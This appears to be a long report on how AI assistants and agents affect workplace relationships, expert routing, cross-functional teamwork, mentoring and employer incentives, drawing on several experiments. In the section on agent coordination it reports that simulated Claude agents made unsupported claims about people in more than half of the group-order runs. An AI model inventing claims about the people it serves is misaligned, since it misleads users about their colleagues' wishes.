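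*Development of a LLM-Based Organizational Activity Awareness System with Self-Refining Prompts* (Ito, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a chatbot that asks members of a group for progress updates and shares the reports. It is meant to build "transactive memory", a group's shared knowledge of who knows what. With continued use, members' understanding of projects and subject areas improved significantly, although the sample was small. Knowing what a colleague is working on gives someone a reason to start a conversation, but the reported improvement was in understanding, not in how often people talked or how close they felt.

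### Choosing between three colleagues

A worked example shows how much depends on what a router counts. Suppose the accountant could take the difficult client's refund to the company's tax expert, the neighbour at the next desk, or the salesperson who manages the client. The router rates each from 0 to 100 on four measures and combines them as follows:

*score = 0.6 × expertise + 0.2 × availability − 0.2 × load + 0.2 × tie*

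"Load" is how much other work and how many questions the person already has. "Tie" is the value of a new working relationship. It is low for the tax expert and the neighbour, whom the accountant already knows well, and high for the salesperson, who deals with the same client but has never spoken to the accountant. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Colleague | Expertise | Availability | Load | Tie | Score from expertise and availability | Score after subtracting load | Score after adding the tie |
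|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax expert | 95 | 50 | 90 | 10 | **67** | 49 | 51 |
| Neighbour | 70 | 90 | 30 | 10 | 60 | **54** | 56 |
| Salesperson | 55 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 49 | 45 | **61** |

A router that looks only at expertise and availability picks the tax expert. If it also subtracts load, it picks the neighbour, and if it then adds the value of a new relationship, it picks the salesperson. The relationship changes the choice only if its weight is above about 0.13, so whoever sets that weight decides how much expertise to give up for a new relationship.

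The value of the tie should fall as the two people get to know each other. Once it drops below 55, the neighbour ranks higher again for a question like this one. The router also needs a minimum for expertise, say 50, so that it never introduces two people who would enjoy meeting but can't solve the problem.

The result is sensitive to errors in estimating expertise. The best model that Watanabe and Ishimaru tested was off by 21 points on average. If the router had overestimated the salesperson's expertise by that much, the true figure would be 34, which is below the minimum, and the salesperson's score would fall from 61 to about 48. Showing the accountant two or three names, with the reason for each, would therefore be safer than choosing one automatically.

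Aardvark's formula also rewarded connection, but it did so by favouring people who were similar to the asker or had friends in common with them, which probably made conversations easier. In a company, the same rule could keep sending accountants to other accountants. A router meant to create new ties has to give some weight to people who differ from the asker and have no friends in common with them.

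### Overloaded experts

Good routing can overload an expert, because it helps everyone find the same person. The question-answering service Aardvark spread requests around, but about 20% of its users still gave 85% of the answers. If a team of ten divided 20 questions a week in the same proportions, two people would answer 17 of them.

Five of the seven experts in the Answer Garden trial feared being overwhelmed, and the experts insisted on a right to refuse questions when they were busy. Some used it for almost half of the study, although none of the outside experts received more than two questions a week. A workplace system would need to give people the same right, set a weekly limit on questions, and include enough people who can answer each kind. It would also have to account for work it doesn't record, such as answering questions in the corridor.

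Recognition helps make the extra work worthwhile, but several Answer Garden experts treated their answers as a public "badge" and wrote long, formal replies when users wanted short ones. A private conversation avoids the pressure of answering in public, and the helper can still get credit afterwards if the record names them.

### Profiles built from messages

Software may have to read much of what people write to find the right person for a problem. Choudhuri and colleagues asked an open question about good and bad uses of AI on shared work. About 6% of the answers included objections to handing personal communication over to AI, or to using AI to profile, rank or evaluate colleagues without their knowledge. These objections were unprompted, so a larger share of people would probably object if asked directly.

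Microsoft's People Skills lets employees edit their profiles or opt out, but administrators can turn the profiling on by default. Managers can use the data to look for skill gaps and plan staffing. Someone happy to take questions about tax may be much less willing to let a guess about their other skills influence who gets the next project. They might then write messages with the profile in mind, or move their franker conversations elsewhere.

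Choudhuri and colleagues recommend letting workers inspect and correct what an AI system assumes about them, and choose what others can see. Employers could go further and use these profiles only to send problems to colleagues. Profiles that people write themselves are even less intrusive, but they go out of date and favour people who are good at describing their skills.

### Unwanted and ignored introductions

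A worker may have good reasons for asking a machine, since the colleague with the best score could be impatient with questions. One of Choudhuri and colleagues' interviewees recalled an AI system suggesting a change of project after a long time on the same one, and found this "rude and aggressive". An introduction meant to improve someone's social life could easily cause the same reaction. The accountant should be able to decline it without giving a reason, and managers shouldn't measure teamwork by how many introductions workers accept.

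The opposite risk is that workers ignore the referrals. A 1968 study of 19 engineers, which Ackerman reviews, found that they went to the most accessible source of technical information rather than the best one. An AI answer already on the screen is about as accessible as a source can be. On 43 occasions in the Answer Garden trial, people opened the window for writing to an expert and then sent nothing.

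People are more likely to follow a referral if it explains what the colleague would add. "She handled this client's last two disputes" gives an accountant a reason to wait for a reply, while "you could also ask sales" does not. Employers should also allow time for people to get used to being referred to colleagues. Answer Garden's users were at first surprised that they could ask a human, or reluctant to bother the experts, even though Ackerman had explained the system repeatedly. After about a month, most treated it as normal.

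To test whether any of this helps, a trial could randomly give some teams a router and others an ordinary assistant, then compare how connected people felt and how meaningful they found their work several months later. It should also count how often people who met through the router contacted each other again without it. For example, if the accountant rings the salesperson directly the next time this client complains, the introduction has led to a working relationship. Counting clicks on a colleague's name would be a poor test.

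## Designing AI to support teamwork across functions

After an AI system has introduced the accountant to the salesperson, the two still have to settle the client's complaint. They work in different functions, which are a company's specialised departments, such as accounting, sales and research. The accountant knows what the rules allow, and the salesperson knows what would keep the client. They could each ask an AI assistant about the other's field or use one together, and the choice affects how much they talk to each other.

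Josette Gevers, who studies teamwork at Eindhoven University of Technology, illustrates the risk with two imaginary software developers, Bob and Inge (Brouwers, *AI can make everyone work faster. What happens to the team?*, 2026). Each gets stuck, asks AI instead of the other, and finishes sooner, but their solutions are incompatible when they put them together. Gevers calls this working on "AI islands", where everyone has a plausible answer but doesn't know what the others have.

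### The Procter & Gamble experiment

The best evidence on AI in cross-functional work comes from the field experiment at Procter & Gamble, reported in *The Cybernetic Teammate* (*Organization Science*, 2026). Between May and July 2024, 791 professionals each spent a day in an online workshop. About half worked in research and development (R&D) and the rest in commercial jobs. They developed ideas for real problems in their own business units, such as baby care or grooming, and knew that unit leaders would see the best proposals.

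The researchers randomly assigned people to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each pair had one R&D professional and one commercial professional. Experts rated every proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing who wrote it or how. The table compares each group with people who worked alone without AI.

| Difference from one person without AI | Pair without AI | One person with AI | Pair with AI |
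|---|---|---|---|
| Quality (standard deviations) | +0.24 | +0.37 | +0.39 |
| Chance of a top-10% proposal (percentage points) | +3.7 (not significant) | +1.9 (not significant) | +9.2 |
| Positive emotions (standard deviations) | +0.27 | +0.46 | +0.64 |
| Negative emotions (standard deviations) | +0.14 (not significant) | −0.23 | −0.24 |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. Pairs with AI scored 0.15 standard deviations higher than pairs without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

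Length does not seem to explain why the experts rated proposals written with AI higher, even though AI more than doubled it, from about 380 words to nearly 900 for people working alone. Among people without AI, longer proposals did not get higher ratings. Everyone also listed five short ideas before choosing one to develop, and those ideas were already better with AI.

When working alone without AI, R&D staff proposed more technical solutions and commercial staff more market-focused ones, but this difference disappeared when they used AI. AI also helped people who rarely worked on new products. Without AI, two of them working together did no better than one working alone, but one working alone with AI scored about a third of a standard deviation higher than one without it.

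The evidence that AI balanced the two perspectives within pairs is weaker. Proposals from pairs without AI fell into a technical cluster and a commercial one, which the researchers attribute to one partner dominating. Proposals from pairs with AI formed a single cluster. However, the statistic used to detect two clusters was 0.564 for the pairs without AI, barely above the usual threshold of about 0.555. The researchers also report that pairs without AI produced balanced solutions, which is hard to reconcile with two clusters.

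People without AI were better at choosing among their own ideas. Pairs without it picked their best idea about half the time, compared with roughly 37% for people with AI and 20% for random choice. One possible reason is that colleagues disagree with each other, while AI tends to approve of whatever its user suggests.

### Understanding colleagues or doing without them

These results could mean that AI helps specialists understand each other. An R&D chemist who has asked AI how shops choose what to stock can have a better conversation with someone in sales. But the results could also mean that AI lets specialists work without each other. Procter & Gamble's managers had complained that it was hard to find time for both functions to meet, and a chemist who can write a balanced proposal alone no longer needs the meeting.

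The second reading has more direct support, because people working alone with AI produced balanced proposals. Nobody tested whether the pairs understood each other's work better afterwards. The researchers estimate that about 60% of AI's benefit to people working alone came from replacing something a partner would have provided. They call this estimate indicative and base it on the smaller gain for pairs (0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.37 for individuals). Pairs may also have gained less because their proposals were already better without AI, and so harder to improve.

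Gevers emphasises the top-ranked ideas. About 15% of proposals from pairs with AI reached the top tenth, compared with just under 8% of those from one person with AI. But a pair takes up two people's time. If two people worked separately with AI, each with a chance of just under 8%, the chance of at least one top proposal would also be about 15%. The company would get two proposals instead of one, though someone would have to recognise the better one.

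An employer who looks only at these scores therefore has little reason to keep people in pairs. The stronger reasons apply after the workshop, when both functions are needed to make and sell a new nappy. A commercial manager who helped design it will probably be more willing to defend it when costs rise.

The emotional results don't show whether partners built a relationship either. Participants rated their enthusiasm, energy, excitement, anxiety, frustration and distress before and after the task, but none of these ratings was about the partner. Someone can leave a workshop excited about a new tool and never contact their partner again. Having a human partner still seemed to improve people's mood when they used AI, since positive emotions rose by about 0.18 standard deviations more in pairs with AI than in individuals with it.

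Lasting relationships depend on events that a one-day workshop leaves out, such as returning a favour or recovering from an argument. Most of the partners hardly knew each other and met only online. The researchers acknowledge that less frustration may not be a good sign, because some disagreement helps people find better ideas.

### Private chats and shared workspaces

When someone uses AI in a private chat, a colleague sees only the finished work, whereas in a shared workspace both people can see the questions and answers and add to them. In Chow and colleagues' vignette experiment, private AI use reduced interest in a colleague's help far more than visible use did. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) offers the hypothesis that private sessions may also push a team's members towards different views.

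In *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming*, Daryanto, Wilhelm and colleagues (2026) observed twenty computer science students solving programming problems in three arrangements: alone with an AI; with a partner, each with a personal AI; and with a partner and one AI that both could see and talk to. In all three, the AI could also offer suggestions without being asked.

| Average | Alone with AI | Partner, personal AI | Partner, shared AI |
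|---|---|---|---|
| Remarks per student | 36 | 134 | 144 |
| Responsibility for understanding the AI's suggestions (1–7) | 2.8 | 2.6 | 6.1 |
| How disruptive the AI was (1–7) | 6.0 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Share of code written by AI | 23% | 1.2% | 1.4% |

Having a partner made the students talk far more and copy much less code from the AI. Sharing one AI instead of using one each made little further difference to how much they talked or copied, but the students felt more responsible for understanding the AI's suggestions and found it much less disruptive. One student explained that with personal AIs, the two partners had different information and were not working towards the same goal. The students solved about as many problems in every arrangement.

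The partner therefore seems to affect conversation more than the shared screen does. One pair hardly spoke and took 56% of its code from the AI, which one of them attributed to habit. The sample was also small, and students practising together have more reason to explain their thinking than employees with a deadline do.

An employer could go further and require people to use AI together. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc. Pairs had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for using AI in their part of the business. Half of the pairs used Copilot however they liked. The others had to meet online, discuss the plan and then ask Copilot to draft it from the transcript.

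Only 71 of the 97 pairs required to follow the procedure produced a document, compared with 93 of the 97 pairs that worked freely. Documents from the first group also scored lower, at 10.7 out of 22 compared with 15.6.

Several flaws in the design make the size of this gap uncertain. All the free pairs worked in the morning and the others in the afternoon. An AI model graded the documents and gave longer ones higher scores, which explains about a third of the gap. Many pairs never managed to meet online. But the 22 pairs that followed the procedure and produced a document averaged only 12.5.

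This shows that a compulsory procedure can use up the time people need for the work. It isn't evidence against colleagues talking before they use AI, since the free pairs could talk as much as they wanted. Copilot also had only the transcript, so it lacked whatever the partners knew but hadn't said.

Gevers recommends the simpler approach of writing the prompt and checking the answer together. While the accountant and the salesperson decide what to tell the AI, the salesperson may bring up the client's past disputes. This discussion is useful whether or not the AI gives a good answer.

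### AI that answers and AI that prompts people to speak

AI can supply ideas in a meeting, or it can act as a facilitator and help people contribute their own. The facilitator role seems better suited to cross-functional work, where each person knows something the others don't. It may also avoid the problem of an AI teammate talking so much that people respond less to each other.

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, tested a facilitator based on GPT-4o in a large experiment. Groups of five had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. The researchers gave each person a different set of facts that favoured the wrong city, so the group could find the best one only by pooling what its members knew. If each good fact counts as one point and each bad fact as minus one, the best city, Eldoron, scored 6 on all the facts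 and Myloria scored 2. But on each person's own facts, Myloria scored 3 and Eldoron only 1 or 2.

Each of the 281 groups had either no help, a single reminder to share information, a human facilitator or the AI facilitator. The human facilitators were ordinary participants, not professionals.

| Result | No help | Reminder | Human facilitator | AI facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups in which everyone added a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
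| Groups that chose the best city | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups with no help. The AI probably achieved this by calling on people. It addressed a particular member in 68% of its messages, while the human facilitators did so in 25% of theirs.

The extra facts did not lead to better decisions, and the differences in how often groups chose Eldoron could be due to chance. People seem to have given more weight to facts about Myloria, which they had favoured from the start.

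The AI facilitator also did not bring people closer. In every condition, between 77% and 80% of members said they would rather repeat the task with the same group than with a new one. Members also felt equally able to contribute in each condition. An AI facilitator can get quiet members to speak, at least among strangers, but speaking once when called on does not necessarily make them feel valued.

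By contrast, *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) found that a bot that supplied its own arguments did not make participation more equal. In the second of its two studies, people felt they had less opportunity to take part when the bot was present, whether it appeared as a moderator or a participant, and whether or not they knew it was an AI.

Facilitators may not need to say much. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* used an AI that sent a message at least every 90 seconds, averaging 79 words. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) compared an expert facilitator with an AI facilitator that had learned how to run discussions. The AI facilitator took about a quarter fewer turns, and participants felt equally heard. The two were tested in separate studies, so differences between the participants may have affected the comparison.

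AI can also help between meetings. In *Opportunities and Barriers for AI Feedback on Meeting Inclusion in Socioorganizational Teams*, Houtti, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built an agent called Emily that asks each person privately how a meeting went. If the person agrees, Emily passes the feedback on anonymously before the next meeting. It then asks the recipient to set a goal, such as interrupting less, and to remember a time when they fell short of it.

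In a laboratory study of 28 people who already knew each other, Emily made speaking times more equal and improved the meetings. A trial with ten people at a small consulting firm was less successful. Participants couldn't judge how credible a criticism was without knowing who had made it, and they were reluctant to disturb the hierarchy. They mostly used Emily for private reflection. Emily has the same weakness as the anonymous questions in Answer Garden, because it spares people the embarrassment of speaking to a colleague by replacing direct contact with that colleague.

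### One assistant each or one for the group

An early experiment found little difference in average results between giving a team one AI and giving every member their own. In *Generative AI Enhances Team Performance and Reduces Need for Traditional Teams* (Li, Zhou and Mikel-Hong, 2024), 122 teams of three to five people wrote articles and planned a business strategy. Judges rated the quality of the work 5.6 out of 10 for teams without AI and 6.0 for both kinds of team with ChatGPT.

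Teams with one AI per person had more extreme results, both good and bad. They did better when one or two members did most of the work with AI. That may be efficient, but the other members could end up with little to do.

Many people now delegate whole tasks to AI agents, which can book appointments or edit shared files by themselves. If an accountant's agent and a salesperson's agent draw on the same budget, the agents have to reach an agreement, and their users may never know there was a conflict.

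*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated such conflicts in 77 scenarios. It compared a single "coordinator" agent that served everyone with teams in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could message each other. The table gives Claude Opus 5's results as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

| Shared resource | Separate agents | One coordinator |
|---|---|---|
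| Researchers' computing budget | 30% | 64% |
| Software release queue | 81% | 92% |
| Clinic appointments | 71% | 84% |

In a fourth setting, groups placed a shared food order or made a booking, and one user had a particular request. The coordinator followed that request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

The agents failed in ways that would annoy colleagues. In the largest teams sharing a computing budget, most agents did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the group orders, the agent placing the order almost always received the user's request, but often placed the order before the message entered its working context. Claude agents also made unsupported claims about people in more than half of these runs. An agent that does this could invent a colleague's preference and order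 the wrong lunch for them.

Separate agents don't have to perform worse. In the clinic, clearer instructions to book urgent patients the same day, act on what other callers said and finish each booking raised Opus 5's success rate from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. When Opus 5's failed group-order runs were repeated with a rule that stopped agents from paying until they had read their messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when they were repeated without it. But each setting needed a different fix, and an office may not know which one it needs until something has gone wrong.

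### How far simulations apply to offices

*Worse Together* is good evidence about how agents treat each other when people leave them alone, because it tests models that people use on tasks that resemble real ones. It is weaker evidence about offices, because no people took part. In an office, a salesperson who noticed that the budget had run out would call the accountant. The researchers also designed the scenarios to create conflicts, so the results do not show how often agents would clash in an ordinary week.

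AI agents are poor stand-ins for real people. In a simulated traffic problem, *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) found that the same warning had opposite effects on which road agents and people chose. Similar caution applies to *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which used simulated colleagues to test shared group memory and ways of dividing responsibility. The paper says that data from real people are still needed to check how realistic these colleagues are.

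A group can get a good outcome without its members building good relationships. Suppose one AI coordinator divides the budget between accounting and sales so well that nobody complains. Two colleagues avoid an argument, but they may also lose their only reason to speak that month. If an employer wants people to know each other, the coordinator should settle routine conflicts itself and bring the important ones to both people, with a short explanation of what each side needs.

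### The costs of visible AI use

When people use AI together, a colleague can notice a problem and offer to help, but the person prompting the AI may feel judged. In Daryanto and colleagues' experiment, one student felt pressure not to be "looked down upon by being reliant on AI". This pressure can also make people more careful. Another student said that being watched made them try to understand the code before copying it.

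This worry would probably be stronger at work, where a colleague's opinion can affect someone's next project. It is reasonable, since people do think less of colleagues who are open about using AI. Facilitators can also embarrass people. A message such as "Red, we haven't heard from you" may be welcome in an anonymous chat but humiliating in front of a director. *Designing AI-Supported Focus Groups* (2026), which reviews research on such prompts, reports that giving people control affects how comfortable they are and whether they accept being prompted.

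Being visible to managers is a separate problem, which the students didn't face because no manager was reading their prompts. In a company, the record that lets a salesperson offer help could also let a manager preparing an appraisal count the accountant's basic questions. Private chats don't necessarily prevent this, because an employer may be able to read conversations on its own systems even when colleagues can't. Workers could then be monitored by managers without getting help from colleagues.

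People who feel watched can take their questions elsewhere. If an accountant asks the awkward ones on a personal phone, the shared workspace will contain only the questions that make the accountant look clever, so colleagues will have less reason to offer help.

An employer can reduce these downsides by letting people start conversations in private and choose what to share, and by keeping the record out of appraisals. But people are unlikely to share a problem that embarrasses them. A compromise would be to show colleagues the subject of a conversation but not its contents. The salesperson could then see that the accountant was working on the client's refund, but not that the accountant had needed three attempts to understand the tax rule.

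## What employers can change and who bears the cost

Suppose the accountant's company set aside an hour a week for accountants and salespeople to discuss difficult clients together. The company would pay for that hour, which is 2.5% of a 40-hour week. Managers' decision would depend partly on who would lose if they refused.

Some of the harm from weaker relationships falls on the employer. Staff who don't feel attached to their colleagues may leave, and replacing them takes time and money. People who work separately may duplicate each other's work or, like Gevers's two developers, produce solutions that don't fit together. Newcomers may never learn how experienced colleagues handle an awkward client. People may also volunteer fewer ideas, as participants did in the slogan experiment by Nikolova and colleagues when they thought AI had written the slogans.

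Other losses fall only on the worker. The accountant's neighbour, who no longer gets questions about refunds, may feel less needed but still process as many invoices as before and stay until retirement. The company then loses nothing it measures and gains the time the neighbour used to spend answering those questions.

### Designing jobs for the person about to leave

In *Power and Dignity in the Low-Wage Labor Market*, Dube, Naidu and Reich (2022) studied how much Walmart workers care about relationships compared with pay. They recruited workers through Facebook advertisements and asked them whether they would quit for hypothetical jobs with randomly varied wages and conditions. Four of the conditions made up what the researchers call dignity: being able to express yourself, having coworkers you can rely on for help, having a supervisor who treats you with respect, and having a supervisor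 who treats everyone fairly.

Workers valued a one-standard-deviation increase in dignity as much as a pay rise of 6 to 8%. The researchers estimate that losing that much dignity would raise the share of workers willing to quit by 3.5 percentage points. Employers therefore have some reason to protect it.

Employers may still provide too little dignity at work. In one economic model, an employer who can keep most staff without matching every rival offer sets conditions to keep the workers closest to leaving. Those workers tend to care more about pay, and less about dignity, than their average colleague.

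In an invented example, a company has ten accountants, and giving them a weekly hour with the sales team costs $30 per person. Eight of them value the hour at $50 each, but the two most likely to leave value it at $5. A raise of $30 a week is a better way to keep those two. If the company gives everyone the raise instead of the hour, the accountants gain a total of $300 a week, less than the $410 the hour would have been worth to them. The other eight would have preferred the hour, but they stay anyway. If they could easily find it at another firm, the company would have to offer it too.

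### How much pay people give up for meaningful work

American professionals would give up 23% of their lifetime earnings for a job that was always meaningful, according to a popular estimate that Big Think reports from a survey of 2,285 of them. No employer can offer such a job, and people may overstate how much they would give up when the choice is hypothetical.

Studies that ask people to choose between specific jobs produce much lower figures. *The Value of Working Conditions in the United States* (Maestas, Mullen and colleagues, 2018) gave 1,815 US workers ten choices each between two jobs that differed in pay and other conditions. Workers valued frequent rather than occasional opportunities to benefit society at 3.9% of wages, setting their own schedule at 9.0%, and ten days of paid time off at 16.4%.

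De Schouwer, Gsottbauer and colleagues (2023), in *Work Meaning and Fair Wages*, asked people for the lowest wage they would accept for jobs that helped others to different degrees. In the Netherlands, people accepted 5.5% less on average for a more helpful job, and in Germany they accepted 2.3% less. But fewer than half would accept lower pay for a more helpful job, and about 20% wanted higher pay. People who cared more about fairness were less willing to take a cut, perhaps because they thought someone who contributes more should earn more.

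*Work Meaning and the Flexibility Puzzle* (De Schouwer and Kesternich, 2024) estimates that Dutch women would give up 6.7 to 9.0% of their wages for meaningful work, compared with 4.5 to 4.8% for Dutch men.

All three choice studies define meaningful work as work that benefits others, so they offer little evidence about relationships between colleagues. The Walmart estimate of the value of dignity is more relevant. For someone earning $40,000 a year, one standard deviation of dignity would be worth $2,400 to $3,200 a year. AI's effect on dignity is probably much smaller. If AI lowered dignity by a tenth of a standard deviation, each worker would lose the equivalent of $240 to $320 a year, which is easy to overlook but adds up in a large company.

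### Why pay may not make up for a slow loss

In standard economic theory, unpleasant jobs have to pay more because otherwise nobody would take them. If AI made accounting lonelier, employers would have to raise accountants' pay, and so would bear the cost themselves. This would happen only if accountants noticed that the job had become lonelier and had better jobs to move to.

A gradual loss is hard to notice. If colleagues have one fewer conversation each month, the job doesn't get worse on any particular day, so nobody asks for a raise to make up for it. People hired later don't know what the job used to be like. Someone who asks AI instead of a colleague doesn't count what the conversation would have been worth to that colleague, so nobody keeps track of the total loss.

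Quitting may not help either, because if most employers adopt AI at about the same time, other jobs will have become lonelier too. Someone who quits also gives up whatever friendships remain at the old workplace, so the people with the most friendships to lose may be the least willing to threaten to quit.

Wages don't reliably reflect working conditions, even those that everyone can see. Maestas and colleagues compared people's stated preferences with actual pay and found that the conditions people preferred often came with higher wages rather than lower ones. This doesn't rule out extra pay for bad conditions, since workers with sought-after skills tend to get both good pay and good conditions. But a company can't conclude from its wage bill that its staff have lost nothing.

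### Loneliness and the intention to leave

Surveys of lonely workers seem to provide the strongest support for the argument from turnover. According to Canadian HR Reporter, highly lonely employees in Hadley and Wright's survey reported 27% lower job satisfaction and a 90% greater intention to quit than employees with low loneliness. For moderately lonely employees, the differences were 13% and 46%.

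These figures may not support a reliable forecast. Taken at face value, they imply that the average intention to quit would fall by about 24% if an employer could make the 52% of respondents with medium or high loneliness no lonelier than the rest.

But the survey doesn't show that loneliness makes people want to leave. Someone who has already decided to go may stop joining colleagues for lunch, and a bad manager can make people both lonely and eager to quit. No realistic programme would end loneliness. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, two weeks without AI lowered it by only 0.10 standard deviations. If an employer achieved the same reduction, and loneliness explained the whole difference, the average intention to quit would fall by only about 2%. Many people who intend to quit never do.

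A 2018 report described in the World Economic Forum's *9 out of 10 Americans would take a pay cut* estimates what meaningful work earns an employer by combining two links. People who find their work meaningful are more satisfied, and satisfied people tend to be more productive. Neither link shows what would happen if an employer made work more meaningful. To find out, an employer has to change something for some staff and not for others.

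### When AI takes over a supervisor's attention

In *Let Me Check on You*, Nikolova (2026) tested how people view a job in which AI does part of a supervisor's work. In October and November 2025, 2,172 Dutch adults read about a 40-year-old assembly-line worker at a factory that was introducing a new safety system. The system looked for faulty machines, missing protective equipment and signs of tiredness, and recommended actions such as taking a break. Each participant read one of three versions, chosen at random, in which trained human supervisors, an AI system or both together would do this. Participants rated the job before and after learning about the system.

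| Difference from human supervisors (standard deviations) | AI only | AI and humans together |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| Meaningfulness | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Social value of the job | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Respect for workers' dignity | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| Respect for workers' privacy | −0.44 | −0.43 |
| Effectiveness | −0.08 (not significant) | +0.03 (not significant) |
| Fair wage for the job | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.04 (not significant) |

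Being noticed is part of mattering. A supervisor who suggests a break because someone looks tired has noticed that person, but a sensor can give the same advice without anyone noticing. If this lack of attention explained the fall in meaningfulness, keeping a human supervisor should have prevented at least some of it. Nikolova expected this, but combining AI with a human supervisor did no better than AI alone.

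The much larger falls in dignity and privacy suggest another explanation, which is that people dislike the idea of a machine watching someone all day, even if a human supervisor is also involved. Participants may also have imagined the supervisor in the mixed system as someone who passes on its alerts. Either way, employers can't assume that keeping a manager involved will protect the meaning of the job. Limiting what the system records might do more, though the experiment didn't test that.

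The wage result supports the doubts about pay. Participants thought the job was less meaningful and less satisfying with AI, but they didn't think the worker should earn more for doing it.

The effects on meaningfulness are small, roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Participants judged how a fictional worker would feel, and only about half of them had a job themselves. Safety monitoring on an assembly line is also very different from a manager asking an accountant how a client meeting went, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about that kind of attention.

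### Protected time and mentoring

The best evidence for setting aside time for colleagues to talk comes from a field experiment at a sales company. In *Workplace Knowledge Flows*, Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues (2020) encouraged some staff to discuss their sales techniques with a randomly chosen partner in short meetings. This raised sales considerably, especially for people paired with a high performer. Twenty weeks after the experiment ended, staff who had been given meetings were still selling 18 to 21% more than expected, according to Tulane University's *Is working remotely an obstacle to knowledge exchange?* (2020).

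Sandvik thinks people had gone without advice more because asking was hard than because colleagues were unwilling to help. A scheduled meeting makes asking easier, because nobody has to interrupt a colleague or explain why they need help.

A second experiment tested mentoring at a call-centre company. In 2019, *Should Human Capital Development Programs be Mandatory or Voluntary?* followed 591 new sales agents. In some training groups, the company gave a random half of the newcomers a mentor without asking whether they wanted one. In others, only newcomers who had said they were interested could get one. Each pair was supposed to meet for 30 minutes a week for four weeks.

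Automatic mentoring raised daily revenue by 19% over the first two months, and a little under half of the gain lasted for six months. Voluntary mentoring had no effect. One reason is that the 17% who declined a mentor were weaker sellers, and the newcomers most likely to decline gained the most when mentoring was automatic. The company spent $97,000 on the automatic programme and took in an extra $536,000, though that is revenue, not profit.

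The published article reports that mentoring had no effect on retention, although an earlier version of the study, *Should Workplace Programs be Voluntary or Mandatory?* (Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues, 2021), reported that mentored agents were more likely to stay for their first 30 days. An employer who wants mentoring to pay for itself should therefore count on better work rather than on people staying longer.

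Both experiments took place before AI assistants were common, and employers have less reason to provide mentoring now. The gains seem to have come mainly from experienced staff passing on what they knew. AI can now do some of that, and several studies that Nikolova and colleagues review find that it helps less experienced workers most. If an assistant can teach newcomers sales skills more cheaply than a mentor can, the remaining benefit of mentoring is that newcomers have someone they know and can turn to. Neither experiment measured how much newcomers valued this, or whether it made their work more meaningful.

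### Norms, credit and a say in how AI arrives

A norm about when to consult a person could be as simple as "ask AI about the bookkeeping rule, but ring the salesperson before you refuse a client a refund". Only 33% of the workers in Hadley and Wright's survey had received any guidance from their leaders on how AI might affect relationships at work. Hadley and Wright recommend keeping coaching, mentoring and conflict resolution mainly human. The advice is sensible, but their survey did not test it. The best support is indirect and comes from research, reviewed by Chow and colleagues, that linked a workplace's norms to how readily people ask for help.

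Employers can set norms at little expense, but norms don't help workers who have no time to follow them. An accountant who is supposed to call the salesperson but has to close 40 cases a day will ask AI instead.

The evidence on giving people credit for helping is mixed. In *Workplace Knowledge Flows*, some pairs of workers earned a bonus for raising their joint sales. Their sales rose only while the bonus lasted, and adding the bonus to the meetings achieved little more than the meetings did alone. Sandvik and colleagues conclude that such bonuses are neither necessary nor sufficient for people to share knowledge. But a bonus for joint sales rewards the result rather than the help. The mentors in the call-centre experiment got something closer to credit for helping, because they volunteered on the understanding that it would look good when they applied for promotion. Since they all had the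 same incentive, we can't tell from the experiment how much it mattered.

Employers can give workers a say in how AI is introduced. Lewis (2023), in *Worker Voice, Surveillance, and Remote Work*, found that workers would give up 3% of their wages for a union, 4% for a human resources department that actively asks for their views, and 5% for a group in which workers and managers solve problems together. These figures show how much workers value a say, but not whether it protects relationships. It could help because staff know which conversations matter, while a manager who sees only the number of questions may regard all of them as interruptions. But workers might also use their say to ask for more AI and fewer meetings.

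### Workers who want less contact

In the job-choice study by Maestas and colleagues, people were willing to give up 8.4% of their wages to work alone rather than in a team judged as a group, but only 2.0% if team members were judged individually. They therefore object mostly to depending on other people's performance, not to their company. An employer who wants accountants and salespeople to cooperate should be careful about tying their pay to each other's results.

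Preferences also varied widely by age. People aged 25 to 34 valued working alone, rather than in a team judged as a group, at 3.3% of wages, while those aged 62 and over valued it at 17.8%. A weekly team lunch could appeal to some colleagues and be a chore for others.

Compulsory contact can also exclude people. De Schouwer and Kesternich found that jobs with more personal contact tend to be more meaningful but less flexible, and that Dutch mothers would give up nearly 10% of their wages for flexibility. If the hour with the sales team is in the office at half past four, parents collecting their children will miss it, and their colleagues will get to know each other without them. More contact also makes the job worse for someone whose colleagues are unkind.

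These are good reasons not to make people socialise, but in the mentoring experiment the people who benefited most were among the least likely to sign up, which complicates the case for leaving everything to choice. In the accompanying survey, workers' reasons for not joining such programmes included doubts about the benefits, awkwardness about seeking help and lack of time. People ask AI instead of a colleague for much the same reasons.

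The "mandatory" mentoring in that experiment was also fairly loose. Newcomers got a mentor automatically, but some never met theirs, and the mentors were all volunteers. The company arranged a partner, a time and a subject, so newcomers didn't have to admit they wanted help. An employer could set up the accountants' hour with the sales team in the same way, holding it during working hours to discuss real clients and letting people skip it without giving a reason.
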